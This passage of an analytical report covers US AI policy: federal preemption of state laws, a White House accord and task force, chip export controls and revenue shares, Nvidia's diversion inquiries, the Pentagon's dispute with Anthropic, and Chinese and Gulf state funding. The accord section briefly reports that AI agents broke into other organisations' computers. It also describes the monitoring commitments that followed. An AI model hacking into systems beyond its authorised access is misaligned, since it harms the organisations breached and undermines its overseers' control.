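States write most of America's AI rules. Their legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group. Companies would rather follow one national standard. Congress can set one through preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject.

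After the Senate dropped the ten-year ban in July 2025, the White House tried to get a similar result without Congress. Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on 11 December 2025, told the Justice Department to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws like Colorado's (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to do this.

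The administration has had some success without winning that legal argument. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI law, and the state replaced it in May 2026 before any court had ruled. EPIC said the new version drops "many important safety and testing requirements". In Utah, Republican state legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a bill requiring large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. The White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the "unfixable" bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A House committee had passed the bill without dissent, but it died in the Senate.

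The pressure doesn't always work. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 even though CCIA had asked him to veto it. Fiefia later defeated a sitting state senator in the Republican primary by more than two to one, and he plans to reintroduce his bill.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June that two House members, California Republican Jay Obernolte and Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, had published a draft bill that would override state laws for three years. That month, 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing a three-year freeze. In July the pair introduced a compromise, the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. It would bar states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident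 reports. States would keep other powers, such as those to protect children.

After the midterms, Trahan began rewriting the bill. Her outline, published on 19 November, would make the federal rules a minimum, so state laws that protect people more would stay in force. Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. As of early December 2026, no federal statute overrides state AI laws, and the most likely bill in the new House would preserve the strongest of them, though Trump could veto it.

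The Justice Department has folded its task force on state laws into a larger one, announced on 5 November. The new task force will organise the department's criminal and civil cases on AI. It will also advise on legislation that promotes AI "without burdensome regulation", according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. The same officials will thus coordinate both cases against misuse of AI and the campaign against state rules.

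CCIA's chief economist estimates that preemption would improve federal finances by about $600 billion through 2035, mostly because faster AI adoption would raise tax revenue. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions. The estimate also concerns how fast businesses adopt AI, which can increase without laboratories building new models any faster.

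### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. That summer, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' computers. The companies agreed to let "independent auditors" assess whether their systems work as intended, and to try to stop their tools from hacking into systems, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty.

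Officials and the six companies met on 3 December to set deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December 2026, each company should have an internal team and an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and should announce how it will check that the models don't enter other systems unexpectedly. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum standards for its internal controls, and it will "aim" to have an independent committee of its board review compliance.

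Under the accord, the companies could have auditors at work within about three months, which is a clear advantage over a statute. Vinh Nguyen, a former AI chief at the National Security Agency, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that self-regulation can be effective if companies work closely with the government and others. But each company hires its own auditor and has its own board committee judge the results. An auditor paid by the company it audits has a reason to be lenient, and no regulator can fine a company for ignoring the findings.

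The Super Intelligence Force, which followed five days later, reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Vice President Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are members. The outside participants include Sacks and Condoleezza Rice, secretary of state under George W. Bush. Trump told the force to make sure that America "continues to lead the World". According to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal, the force's charter calls for a report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, making it due in February 2027.

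The charter gives the force few powers. It can review how companies report hacks and other incidents, and recommend better federal responses "under existing authorities", meaning without waiting for new laws. Officials told the Journal that the force would rely mainly on the industry to manage risk. So far it has produced instructions and meetings, and its most concrete result is the December timetable. In mid-October it told laboratories to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

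The accord is a clear case of open cooperation, since the president announced it and posted the text online. It doesn't obviously speed up AI development, because audits and controls add work for developers. But it could help preserve the current pace if members of Congress decide the companies are already dealing with the problem and drop plans for stricter laws.

### Testing for capture

AI companies do not control every level of American government. California, New York and Illinois have all enacted laws on frontier AI. California's law, from September 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. On 30 September 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. The industry could still have captured a particular government body, and a company that fails to stop a state law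 has more reason to seek help from the federal government.

The evidence from the FTC is mixed. Its proposed policy statement would weaken state laws that protect consumers, which looks like a departure from its own mandate to protect them. But Trump had directed the agency by executive order to write such a statement, so it may have been obeying him rather than the industry. Ferguson now oversees an investigation of the AI laboratories while helping to lead a task force whose first goal is to keep them ahead of China. If the investigation ends in penalties or binding orders, that would be good evidence of independence, but the agency could also close it quietly.

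Some companies have asked for binding rules. Anthropic endorsed California's bill before it passed, and OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules in September 2026. A company may do this because it believes the risks are serious, or because it wants its competitors to bear the same costs. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. So one needs to know what a rule does before treating support from a company that helped write it as evidence for or against regulatory capture.

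The FRONTIER Act's override of state laws is a reason to suspect that the bill serves large AI companies. In the July version, developers would accept audits and incident reports, and in return the states would lose the power to demand more. The large laboratories already do some of this work, so they might get protection from fifty legislatures for little extra work. The more common suspicion, that large companies want rules small ones can't afford, doesn't fit the bill well, because it applies only to developers that spend tens of millions of dollars or more on computing.

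Trahan's rewrite would keep the duties but remove most of that protection. A company that supports the new version would be accepting real constraints, whereas one that supported only the July version probably wanted the override more than the rules. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a panel on 1 December at which CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, hinted at how the industry is likely to respond. He said that preemption for its own sake was not the aim and that the real question was whether there would be "a harmonized national approach". A federal floor would not provide one, because each state could still add different requirements.

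## Where companies and government pull against each other

The White House and most of the large AI companies wanted much the same thing on state AI laws, but they have fought each other over chip exports and military contracts, sometimes in court.

### How chip controls work

A government can slow a rival country's AI by keeping advanced chips from it. In the United States this power belongs to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses sensitive exports.

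BIS introduced broad controls on AI chips for China in October 2022. The controls also covered chipmaking equipment and barred Americans from helping China's advanced chip factories (Mondaq, *Expanded Export Controls On Doing Business With China*, 2022). A company needs a licence to send China any chip above a set performance limit, and BIS normally refuses to grant one. Nvidia soon designed weaker chips for China that fell just under the limit.

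BIS tightened the rules a year later, and Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) sets out the main changes. A new limit on performance density, roughly a chip's computing power relative to its size, stopped buyers from combining many small chips to match a few banned ones. The new rules also stopped companies headquartered in China from buying through foreign subsidiaries.

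Officials gave two reasons for the export controls: keeping China from chips "critical for military advantage" and preserving the American lead in AI. Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) describes the second as BIS's main concern in the 2023 update. Keeping chips from China's army need not help any company, but preserving a commercial lead helps American laboratories by limiting their Chinese competitors' computing power. This comes at the expense of the American companies that sell chips.

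Nvidia had a lot to lose, since China once supplied at least a fifth of its data centre revenue, according to RTTNews' *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026). Jensen Huang argues that Chinese customers who can't buy American chips will buy from Huawei instead, and that a protected home market gives Huawei the money and scale to catch up. Investors were backing Chinese chipmakers. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025) reports that shares in one, Moore Threads, rose 500 percent on their debut in December 2025. But Beijing was already encouraging companies to buy Chinese chips, and it later held up American chips that Washington had approved. Selling chips to China may therefore do less to keep China dependent on American technology than Huang suggests.

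### A share of the sales

The Biden administration issued its broadest export controls in January 2025, days before leaving office. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required licences to export advanced chips almost anywhere, with exceptions for close allies and small orders. Exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The Trump administration announced in May that it was withdrawing the rule, so most of it never took effect.

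In April 2025, however, the new administration began to require licences for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for China to comply with the earlier limits, and the company took a $5.5 billion charge. The government lifted that ban in July. In August Trump announced that Nvidia and its competitor AMD would pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from sales of such chips to China in exchange for export approval.

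On 8 December 2025, Trump approved a much stronger chip, the H200, in return for a 25 percent share. The Justice Department announced a crackdown on H200 smuggling the same day. In *Senator calls for Nvidia CEO to testify on Trump approval*, Alper reports that the White House answered critics who noticed the contrast by saying that smuggled chips go to unknown buyers, while approved chips go to named buyers after a security inspection.

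In January, BIS announced in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that it would judge applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case instead of presuming denial. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Shipments to China could not exceed half the number sold for domestic use, and independent testers had to check the chips in the United States. Exports also could not reduce the supply available to American customers, which protected American AI developers from losing chips to Chinese developers.

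The government still needed a lawful way to collect its share, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. It decided to route the chips, most of which are made in Taiwan, through the United States and charge the 25 percent as an import tariff, according to Asianet Newsable's *Elizabeth Warren Demands Nvidia CEO Testify*. The law firm Pillsbury traces the tariff to an investigation under Section 232. That law allows tariffs on imports that threaten national security, but the government used it to collect money on chips that were only passing through the country.

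A revenue share changes the incentives of the officials who grant licences. Suppose Nvidia asks to sell $10 billion of chips to China. Officials would normally weigh the profits and jobs for Americans against the risk to security. With a 25 percent share, approval also brings the Treasury $2.5 billion. If Nvidia bears the cost, the country is no richer, because the money only moves from the company to the government. But officials can point to the $2.5 billion at once, while any damage to security is uncertain and may come years later. The government earns nothing from a complete ban, and it could not charge for permission if companies were free to sell. It therefore has a financial reason to keep the restriction and to keep granting exceptions.

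The sums so far are too small to explain the policy by themselves. As of March 2026, Nvidia had recorded no revenue from H200 sales to China. In the quarter that ended on 25 October, it sold China $2.4 billion of Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. A quarter of that is $600 million, about what the federal government collects in an hour. HotHardware's *NVIDIA H200 AI Chip Exports To China Finally Approved* cites an estimate that Nvidia could have sold China about $23 billion of H200s in 2025 without the ban, and a quarter of that would still have been less than $6 billion.

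The 15 percent deal could matter more as a precedent. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called it a "beta test" and asked "why not expand it?" in a Bloomberg interview quoted in *US official touts controversial chip deal as 'model'* (2025), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The article also quoted an industry expert who saw the deal as financial coercion of American companies. He had a point, since the companies were paying for permission to make sales that the government had blocked.

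Nvidia stopped shipping Hopper chips to China in November 2026 without giving a reason. The Georgetown researcher Jacob Feldgoise told TechCrunch that China had largely refused to accept them anyway, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland.

### Renting instead of buying

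Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips could often rent them. The 2023 rules banned exports "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but did not specify whether this covered a Malaysian data centre that rented computing power to a Chinese company. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the top importers of advanced American chips, far out of proportion to the size of their economies, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts.

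BIS released a rule against such rentals on 16 November 2026, four days after Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. It published the rule on 19 November, according to BIS's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls* (2026), and formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule at the same time.

Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of computing power. That is roughly 760 H200s, at about 15,800 units each, while the largest training clusters have hundreds of thousands of chips. The limit applies even if an American company runs the data centre. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them, unless the recipient is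 American-owned and the supplier reports to BIS every month. Earlier that month, Nvidia had set a much looser policy, telling data centre operators to get at least 51 percent of their business from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access*.

The rule may be open to legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to advise companies that renting out computing power did not fall under export law, and that it supported a bill that would have given it authority over such rentals. The bill passed the House but never became law. BIS also described the new rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies rarely disclaim authorship of their rules, and WilmerHale takes the phrase as a sign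 of a split within the government.

The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule might cost Nvidia $44–62 billion of data centre revenue in the following year. Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, told investors it would cost nothing overall, because many other customers were waiting for chips. If she is right, the chips that Chinese companies would have rented will go to other customers, often American developers, so a control that seems to hurt the industry could give American laboratories more computing power. The repeal also removed a Biden-era control on exporting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

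The government left its H200 policy in place. On the day BIS released the rule, Trump said "selling the other chips is a good thing", as CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* reports. The government tightened control over rentals, which earned it no revenue share, and kept the licensed sales that earned it one. That fits the incentive revenue sharing creates, but it also fits an ordinary security judgment, since the rental market gave Chinese companies access to newer and more powerful chips than the H200.

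### The inquiries into diverted chips

Diversion happens when chips sold to a permitted buyer end up with a banned one. Investigators suspect Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Its former head is Alice Huang, the executive in the affair over which Jensen Huang (no relation) lost his job for 11 days. Megaspeed has bought more than $4 billion of Nvidia's advanced chips, according to the Associated Press's *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). In December 2025, Megaspeed said there was "no evidence" that it had sent any to China.

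The case set parts of the government against each other. Bessent told CNBC that the Treasury, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Trade Representative had wanted for months to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, which would have restricted the company's access to advanced chips. But he said "Commerce has the pen". In a joint reply with the Justice Department, Commerce said it had opened an investigation in 2024 and inspected Megaspeed's sites in June 2025, before Justice took the lead.

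Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China during a fragile trade truce, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*. If so, the delay was meant to protect the truce, though it also helped Nvidia. Lutnick is due to testify to the Senate Banking Committee on 10 December, CBS News' *Lutnick agrees to testify as Bessent blames him* reports.

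Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang answered questions from House committee leaders in private for nearly 12 hours on 1 December 2026, and the company's general counsel, Tim Teter, followed the next day. On 3 December Huang told the Senate Banking Committee in public that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, a problem Nvidia had long played down. He blamed companies far down the supply chain, according to CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony today*. Huang denied knowingly selling restricted chips to anyone who would divert them, and said he did not believe Megaspeed had diverted any. Yet Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in 2025, after some of its employees objected to an inspection.

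Members of both parties doubted his account. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused Huang of "willful blindness". After Teter's session, he said Nvidia's compliance controls had probably been better suited to a maker of video game chips than to a company at the centre of national security, as KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports.

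Huang also said that the White House had asked Nvidia to donate to Trump's new ballroom and had later given him guidance on his testimony, according to lawmakers quoted in WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). He had regularly deleted his messages, including those with the president. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said that the approval of H200 sales came within a couple of months of Nvidia's $25 million gift, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmaker says Nvidia chief acknowledged some chips 'diverted' to China* (2026).

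A solicited payment followed by a favourable decision is the kind of sequence a charge of capture requires, but the charge also requires some reason to think that Trump would have decided differently without the money. Huang had been lobbying for H200 sales for months, and BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, defended the sales by saying they would strengthen American technology. Trump also wanted good relations with China. The gift was trivial for Nvidia, which earned that much in less than an hour in its latest quarter, so the company had little reason to refuse even if it expected nothing in return. The deleted messages make the question harder to settle, unless other people kept copies.

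Congress may now take some of these decisions away from the president. In December 2025, after Huang met Trump, negotiators dropped the GAIN AI Act from the annual defence bill. The act would have given American buyers priority in buying advanced chips. A year later the Senate's Republican leader called new export limits highly probable, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. One pending bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would let Congress block licences for chip sales to China even if the president wanted to grant them, much as it can with arms sales. Another would require location tracking for advanced chips.

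### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic's dispute was with the government as a customer, unlike Nvidia's, which was over selling to a customer the government distrusted. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for any lawful purpose, and it would not let a private supplier decide how the military operates. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. According to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*, it argued that current models were not reliable enough to make lethal decisions on their own.

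Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply its technology. Days later, on 27 February 2026, he instead declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label the government had historically reserved for foreign adversaries. Military contractors had to cut commercial ties with Anthropic, and Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. The measures threatened far more of Anthropic's business than its Pentagon agreement, because many large companies do some work for the military.

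The armed forces could not stop using Claude immediately. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* reports that they were still using it in the bombing campaign against Iran when Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, temporarily blocked the designation on 26 March.

Anthropic had brought two cases because the Pentagon relied on two laws, and the courts reached opposite results. On 27 August Lin ruled for the company on four of its five claims, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026). She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public and had given it no chance to respond. The Pentagon could still choose another supplier, but it could not invoke national security to retaliate against a critic. According to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply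 Risk Designation Is Illegal*, she also saw contradictions in the government's case, because Hegseth had treated Anthropic's technology as essential days before he called it a threat, and officials kept discussing using its newer model, Mythos, for sensitive work.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. The majority accepted that Anthropic had good intentions, but reasoned that a company that trains its model to refuse certain tasks could also make it refuse work that the Pentagon considers necessary (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The same argument could apply to the other large laboratories, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it,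 but other federal agencies may still use Claude. Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal, and no later ruling was publicly known in early December 2026.

Other laboratories accepted more of the Pentagon's terms. xAI had reportedly agreed to "all lawful use" of its models on classified systems shortly before Anthropic's talks collapsed. OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work within hours of the designation. The contract language it published allowed all lawful purposes, though OpenAI said the deal also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. OpenAI's stated limits sound much like Anthropic's, but the published terms relied heavily on existing law and Pentagon policy, while Anthropic wanted limits that applied even to lawful uses. Because other suppliers were willing to sign, the Pentagon did not need to accept Anthropic's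 limits.

### Fights over terms and fights over speed

Both the companies and the government were divided in these disputes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for strict chip controls in an essay in January 2025, while Nvidia was fighting them. When Anthropic wrote that spring about smugglers who hid chips in fake pregnancy bumps and among live lobsters, Nvidia dismissed the stories as "tall tales". In November Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, so companies can have financial ties without wanting the same policy. Officials were just as divided, and the treasury secretary blamed a cabinet colleague on television.

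A secret bargain between "capital" and "the state" would need someone who could commit each side, and nobody could do that on these questions. Trump could approve H200 sales, but he could not stop Republican committee chairs from questioning Huang under oath. A bargain between particular people is still possible, and if one exists, the House and Senate inquiries have a better chance than most of finding it because they have access to sworn testimony and company records.

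Companies and the government can have these quarrels and still both want AI to advance quickly. In the argument over chips, each side claims that its policy will keep America ahead. Senator Pete Ricketts, who sponsored a bill to keep stronger chips from China, credits the American lead largely to the country's dominance in computing power. Huang says the country can stay competitive only by winning over the world's developers. The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about how the military could use Claude, not about how fast Anthropic should improve it. After its victory in August, the company said it still wanted to work with the government on national security. The blacklisting did not visibly hold Anthropic back, as its reported revenue rate more than tripled between early 2026 and the end of July.

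A conflict between companies and government counts against a joint push for speed only if one side is trying to slow frontier development. Export controls partly meet that standard, because they are meant to slow frontier developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. But their stated aim is to keep American developers ahead, and they may leave them with more chips. A better example is from September 2026, when some American laboratories called for a slower pace and Trump rejected their calls.

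## State and companies in China, the Gulf and Europe

In the United States, private companies put up nearly all the money for frontier AI, while the government helps, regulates or obstructs them. China's government, by contrast, invests heavily and can overrule any company. In Abu Dhabi and Riyadh, the investor and the government are often the same people. The European Union wants more AI computing capacity than private investors have so far paid for.

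### How the Chinese state pays

China's main tool is the guidance fund, a pool of public money that invests like a venture capital firm. A city might put in tax revenue and the proceeds of land sales, and state-owned companies and banks add more. A government agency usually runs the fund and keeps a veto over its investments. Most of the money goes into other funds, which then choose which companies to invest in.

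*Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) traced this money through up to four layers of funds. It found 1,863 government funds with $912 billion of capital by mid-2023. About $184 billion had gone to 9,623 AI firms since 2000.

Government-backed funds are the main reason the usual figure for Chinese AI investment is too low. Stanford HAI puts private investment in Chinese AI companies at $12.4 billion in 2025, about one twenty-third of the American figure, but its database does not account for these funds. It also leaves out what companies spend from their own profits, such as the 380 billion yuan ($53 billion) that Alibaba pledged in February 2025 to spend on cloud computing and AI over three years. The American figure leaves out this kind of company spending too.

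The $184 billion covers more than two decades, so it can't simply be added to the $12.4 billion. If all of it had been invested between 2015 and 2023, the average would be about $20 billion a year. Adding that amount would shrink the American lead in 2025 from 23:1 to about 9:1. Even this probably overstates China's position, because the researchers identified AI firms by keywords in their registrations, including "robotics" and "automation", so much of the money went to companies far from frontier AI.

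The national chip fund, known as the Big Fund, is more concentrated. It has raised close to $100 billion in three rounds since 2014. The latest, in May 2024, raised 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion), nearly the size of the American CHIPS Act. In January 2025 the Big Fund's newest arm and a Shanghai state investor set up a national AI fund with 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion), an amount the four largest American data centre builders together spend in roughly four days.

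Stanford HAI also lists a $138 billion state venture fund for AI and other advanced technologies, which Beijing announced in March 2025. The sum is a 20-year target that includes money Beijing hopes to attract from local governments and private investors.

The Chinese state has also wasted money. The Wire China's *Are Government Stakes the Key to AI Sovereignty* reports that American critics of government shareholdings point to the corruption and losses in China's chip funds. The article argues that these critics overlook a recent change of strategy, which it calls "platform state capitalism". It is too early to tell whether the AI fund will do better.

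### Police contracts and commercial software

The best causal evidence that the Chinese state speeds up AI companies concerns facial recognition. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, studied whether firms that worked for the police went on to produce more software for ordinary customers. A police contract could help a firm do so by giving it access to video for training its algorithms, but it could also take engineers away from commercial products.

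The researchers compared only firms whose first government contract came from a public-security agency. Comparing them with firms that had no police contracts would have been misleading, because the police probably choose better firms. For 387 of the firms, the agency was in an area with an above-median number of high-resolution street cameras per person, so the contract was rich in data. The other 532 had contracts with agencies in areas with fewer cameras per person. The researchers then counted the commercial products that each firm registered before and after its contract.

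Three years after the contract, the firms with more data had released about 1.9 more commercial products than the others (95 percent confidence interval about 0.8 to 2.9), after adjusting for earlier differences between the firms. That is an increase of 20.2 percent over their output before the contract. The same firms also produced 2.9 more products for government, so the extra police work did not crowd out commercial work.

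The data probably caused the increase in software releases. The firms with data-rich contracts were older and better financed, which could also explain the increase, but before their contracts they had released software at much the same pace as the other firms. The effect also remained when the researchers controlled for firm quality and contract value, excluded Beijing and Shanghai, or looked only at firms working outside their home province, where they had fewer political connections.

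The measure of output is weaker than the comparison. A program sorted the software by type of customer with a median accuracy of only 72 percent, and the number of products is a poor measure of their value. The effect still held when the researchers counted only major releases.

The 20 percent figure does not apply to frontier AI. The contracts date from 2013 to 2019, and today's language models learn mostly from text, much of it from the web, so street video is of little use to them. Government health records or satellite images might help some AI companies in a similar way, as Beraja and colleagues suggest, but such data would mostly improve specialised products.

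*AI-tocracy*, by Beraja, Kao and colleagues, found that local unrest led Chinese authorities to buy more facial recognition. The authorities wanted control, and the firms wanted contracts and data. They cooperated openly and needed no secret agreement. Commercial AI developed faster as a side effect, whether or not the police wanted it to.

### Do companies want the state's money?

The study of guidance funds is broader, but its findings are less certain. Government funds chose weaker firms than private investors did. At the time of investment, the average privately funded firm had produced three times as much software as the average government-funded one. But the output of government-funded firms then grew by around 500 percent by the end of 2023, faster than that of privately funded firms.

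This could mean that officials spotted promising firms that private investors had missed, especially in poorer provinces with few venture capitalists. But growth rates also favour firms that start small. A firm that goes from two products to twelve grows by 500 percent, while one that goes from twenty to sixty grows by only 200 percent despite adding four times as many products. Privately funded firms still had higher total output at the end.

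Among AI firms that received both government and private investment, the government invested first in about 71 percent of cases. Private investment was more likely to follow when a government fund invested in the firm directly than when it invested through another fund. Private investors may therefore see direct investment as a sign that officials favour the firm. Beraja and colleagues present these as descriptive patterns, and private investors might have backed many of the same firms anyway.

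Some recipients of state money would rather not have it. *Investing with the Government* (Colonnelli, Li and Liu, 2023) reports an experiment from late 2019 in which 688 managers of Chinese venture capital and private equity funds each rated 20 made-up investors from 1 to 10. The researchers assigned government ties to the investors at random, independently of their other features. The managers had a reason to answer honestly, because the company running the survey promised to use their ratings to introduce them to real investors.

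Government ties lowered the average rating by 0.114 points. The researchers estimate that a typical manager would give up nearly $70 million of potential investment to avoid them. In a follow-up survey, managers complained most about political interference in their decisions. They objected most to the central government and showed no measurable dislike of local governments, which can help with permits and taxes. The best-performing private funds were the most reluctant to have government ties.

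The effect is small on a ten-point scale with an average rating of 6.4, and the managers run investment funds, not AI companies. But the result is consistent with the state having trouble placing money with the firms that need it least. DeepSeek, whose models did most to narrow the gap with American laboratories in early 2025, grew out of a private hedge fund that paid for its early work.

By contrast, the 312 investors in a parallel survey rated a fund 0.65 points higher if it already had government backers, a stronger effect than that of any other feature tested. State money can thus attract other investors even though the managers who work with it dislike the interference. This is consistent with the order in which investors arrived in the study of guidance funds.

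### How China steers companies and stops them

The Chinese government's plans put more weight on using AI than on building the most capable model. The AI Plus programme, published by the State Council (China's cabinet) in August 2025, aims for more than 70 percent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The five-year plan for 2026–2030 extends AI Plus across the economy and calls for technological self-reliance. Wide adoption brings developers revenue, but a factory can use AI to inspect parts for years without needing a frontier model.

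China's clearest advantage is electricity. According to The Next Web (2026), its reserve margin, the generating capacity it has beyond peak demand, has never fallen below 80 percent, which is twice the margin it needs. Some of that capacity is wind and solar power, which is not always available, but a Chinese developer is still less likely than an American one to have servers installed and no power to run them.

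Local governments also subsidise electricity for AI, partly to offset the cost of a national policy favouring Chinese AI chips, which use more power than Nvidia's for the same work. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that provinces including Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting power bills by up to half for large data centres that used domestic chips. Reuters reported the same month that Beijing had told data centres with state funding to use only domestic AI chips.

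This policy helps Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers, but it may slow the companies that train models. The Financial Times reported that DeepSeek delayed a model in 2025 after failing to train it on Huawei's chips, which officials had encouraged it to use. The state may accept such delays because it wants a supply of chips that Washington can't cut off, which could speed up Chinese AI over ten years.

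China's crackdown of 2020–2021 showed how far the state would go against private capital. The government stopped the payments company Ant's share offering, then fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) for abusing its market position. Days after the ride-hailing company Didi raised $4.4 billion in New York, regulators ordered app stores to remove its main app. In July 2021 the government banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects, which destroyed most of a large industry.

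These measures cut the market value of China's technology companies and frightened foreign investors. They probably also reduced the money available for large AI models, because Alibaba and its peers were among the companies best able to pay for them, though nobody has measured by how much. The crackdown was not aimed at AI, and the state kept funding chipmakers throughout. In February 2025 Xi Jinping publicly met technology founders, including Alibaba's Jack Ma, to signal that the government wanted private companies to invest again.

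The Chinese state supports companies when they serve its aims and can withdraw that support within days, so a simple alliance between capital and the state is a poor description of this history. The state also controls what companies release, since a developer has to pass a security assessment and register its model before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public.

### Gulf money in American laboratories

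A sovereign wealth fund invests a country's money, which in the Gulf comes mostly from oil and gas. Through these funds, the state is itself the investor. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and a brother of its president, chairs MGX, an investment company that the Abu Dhabi state fund Mubadala and the AI company G42 founded in 2024. In Saudi Arabia, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs both the Public Investment Fund and Humain, the AI company that the fund owns.

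It makes little sense to look for capture or collusion inside a body where the same people represent both the state and the company. The relations worth testing are those that Gulf states have with American companies and with the US government.

MGX has invested in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, and is one of the four founding investors in Stargate. Qatar's sovereign fund has also invested in Anthropic and xAI. According to Stanford HAI, Amazon's cloud business and Humain announced a $5 billion plan for AI infrastructure in May 2025.

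A memo to staff from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggests that Gulf money mattered for the speed of AI development. In the memo, which Wired published in July 2025, he explained why the company would seek Gulf investment despite his misgivings about enriching dictators. He wrote that the region had $100 billion or more to invest and that staying at the frontier would be substantially harder without that money. He had a reason to stress the need, since he was justifying an unpopular decision. Anthropic's revenue has also grown so much since then that his argument may no longer hold.

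### The chip agreement of May 2025

The Gulf states had money and energy but needed American permission to import advanced chips. Within ten days in May 2025, they got most of what they had asked for:

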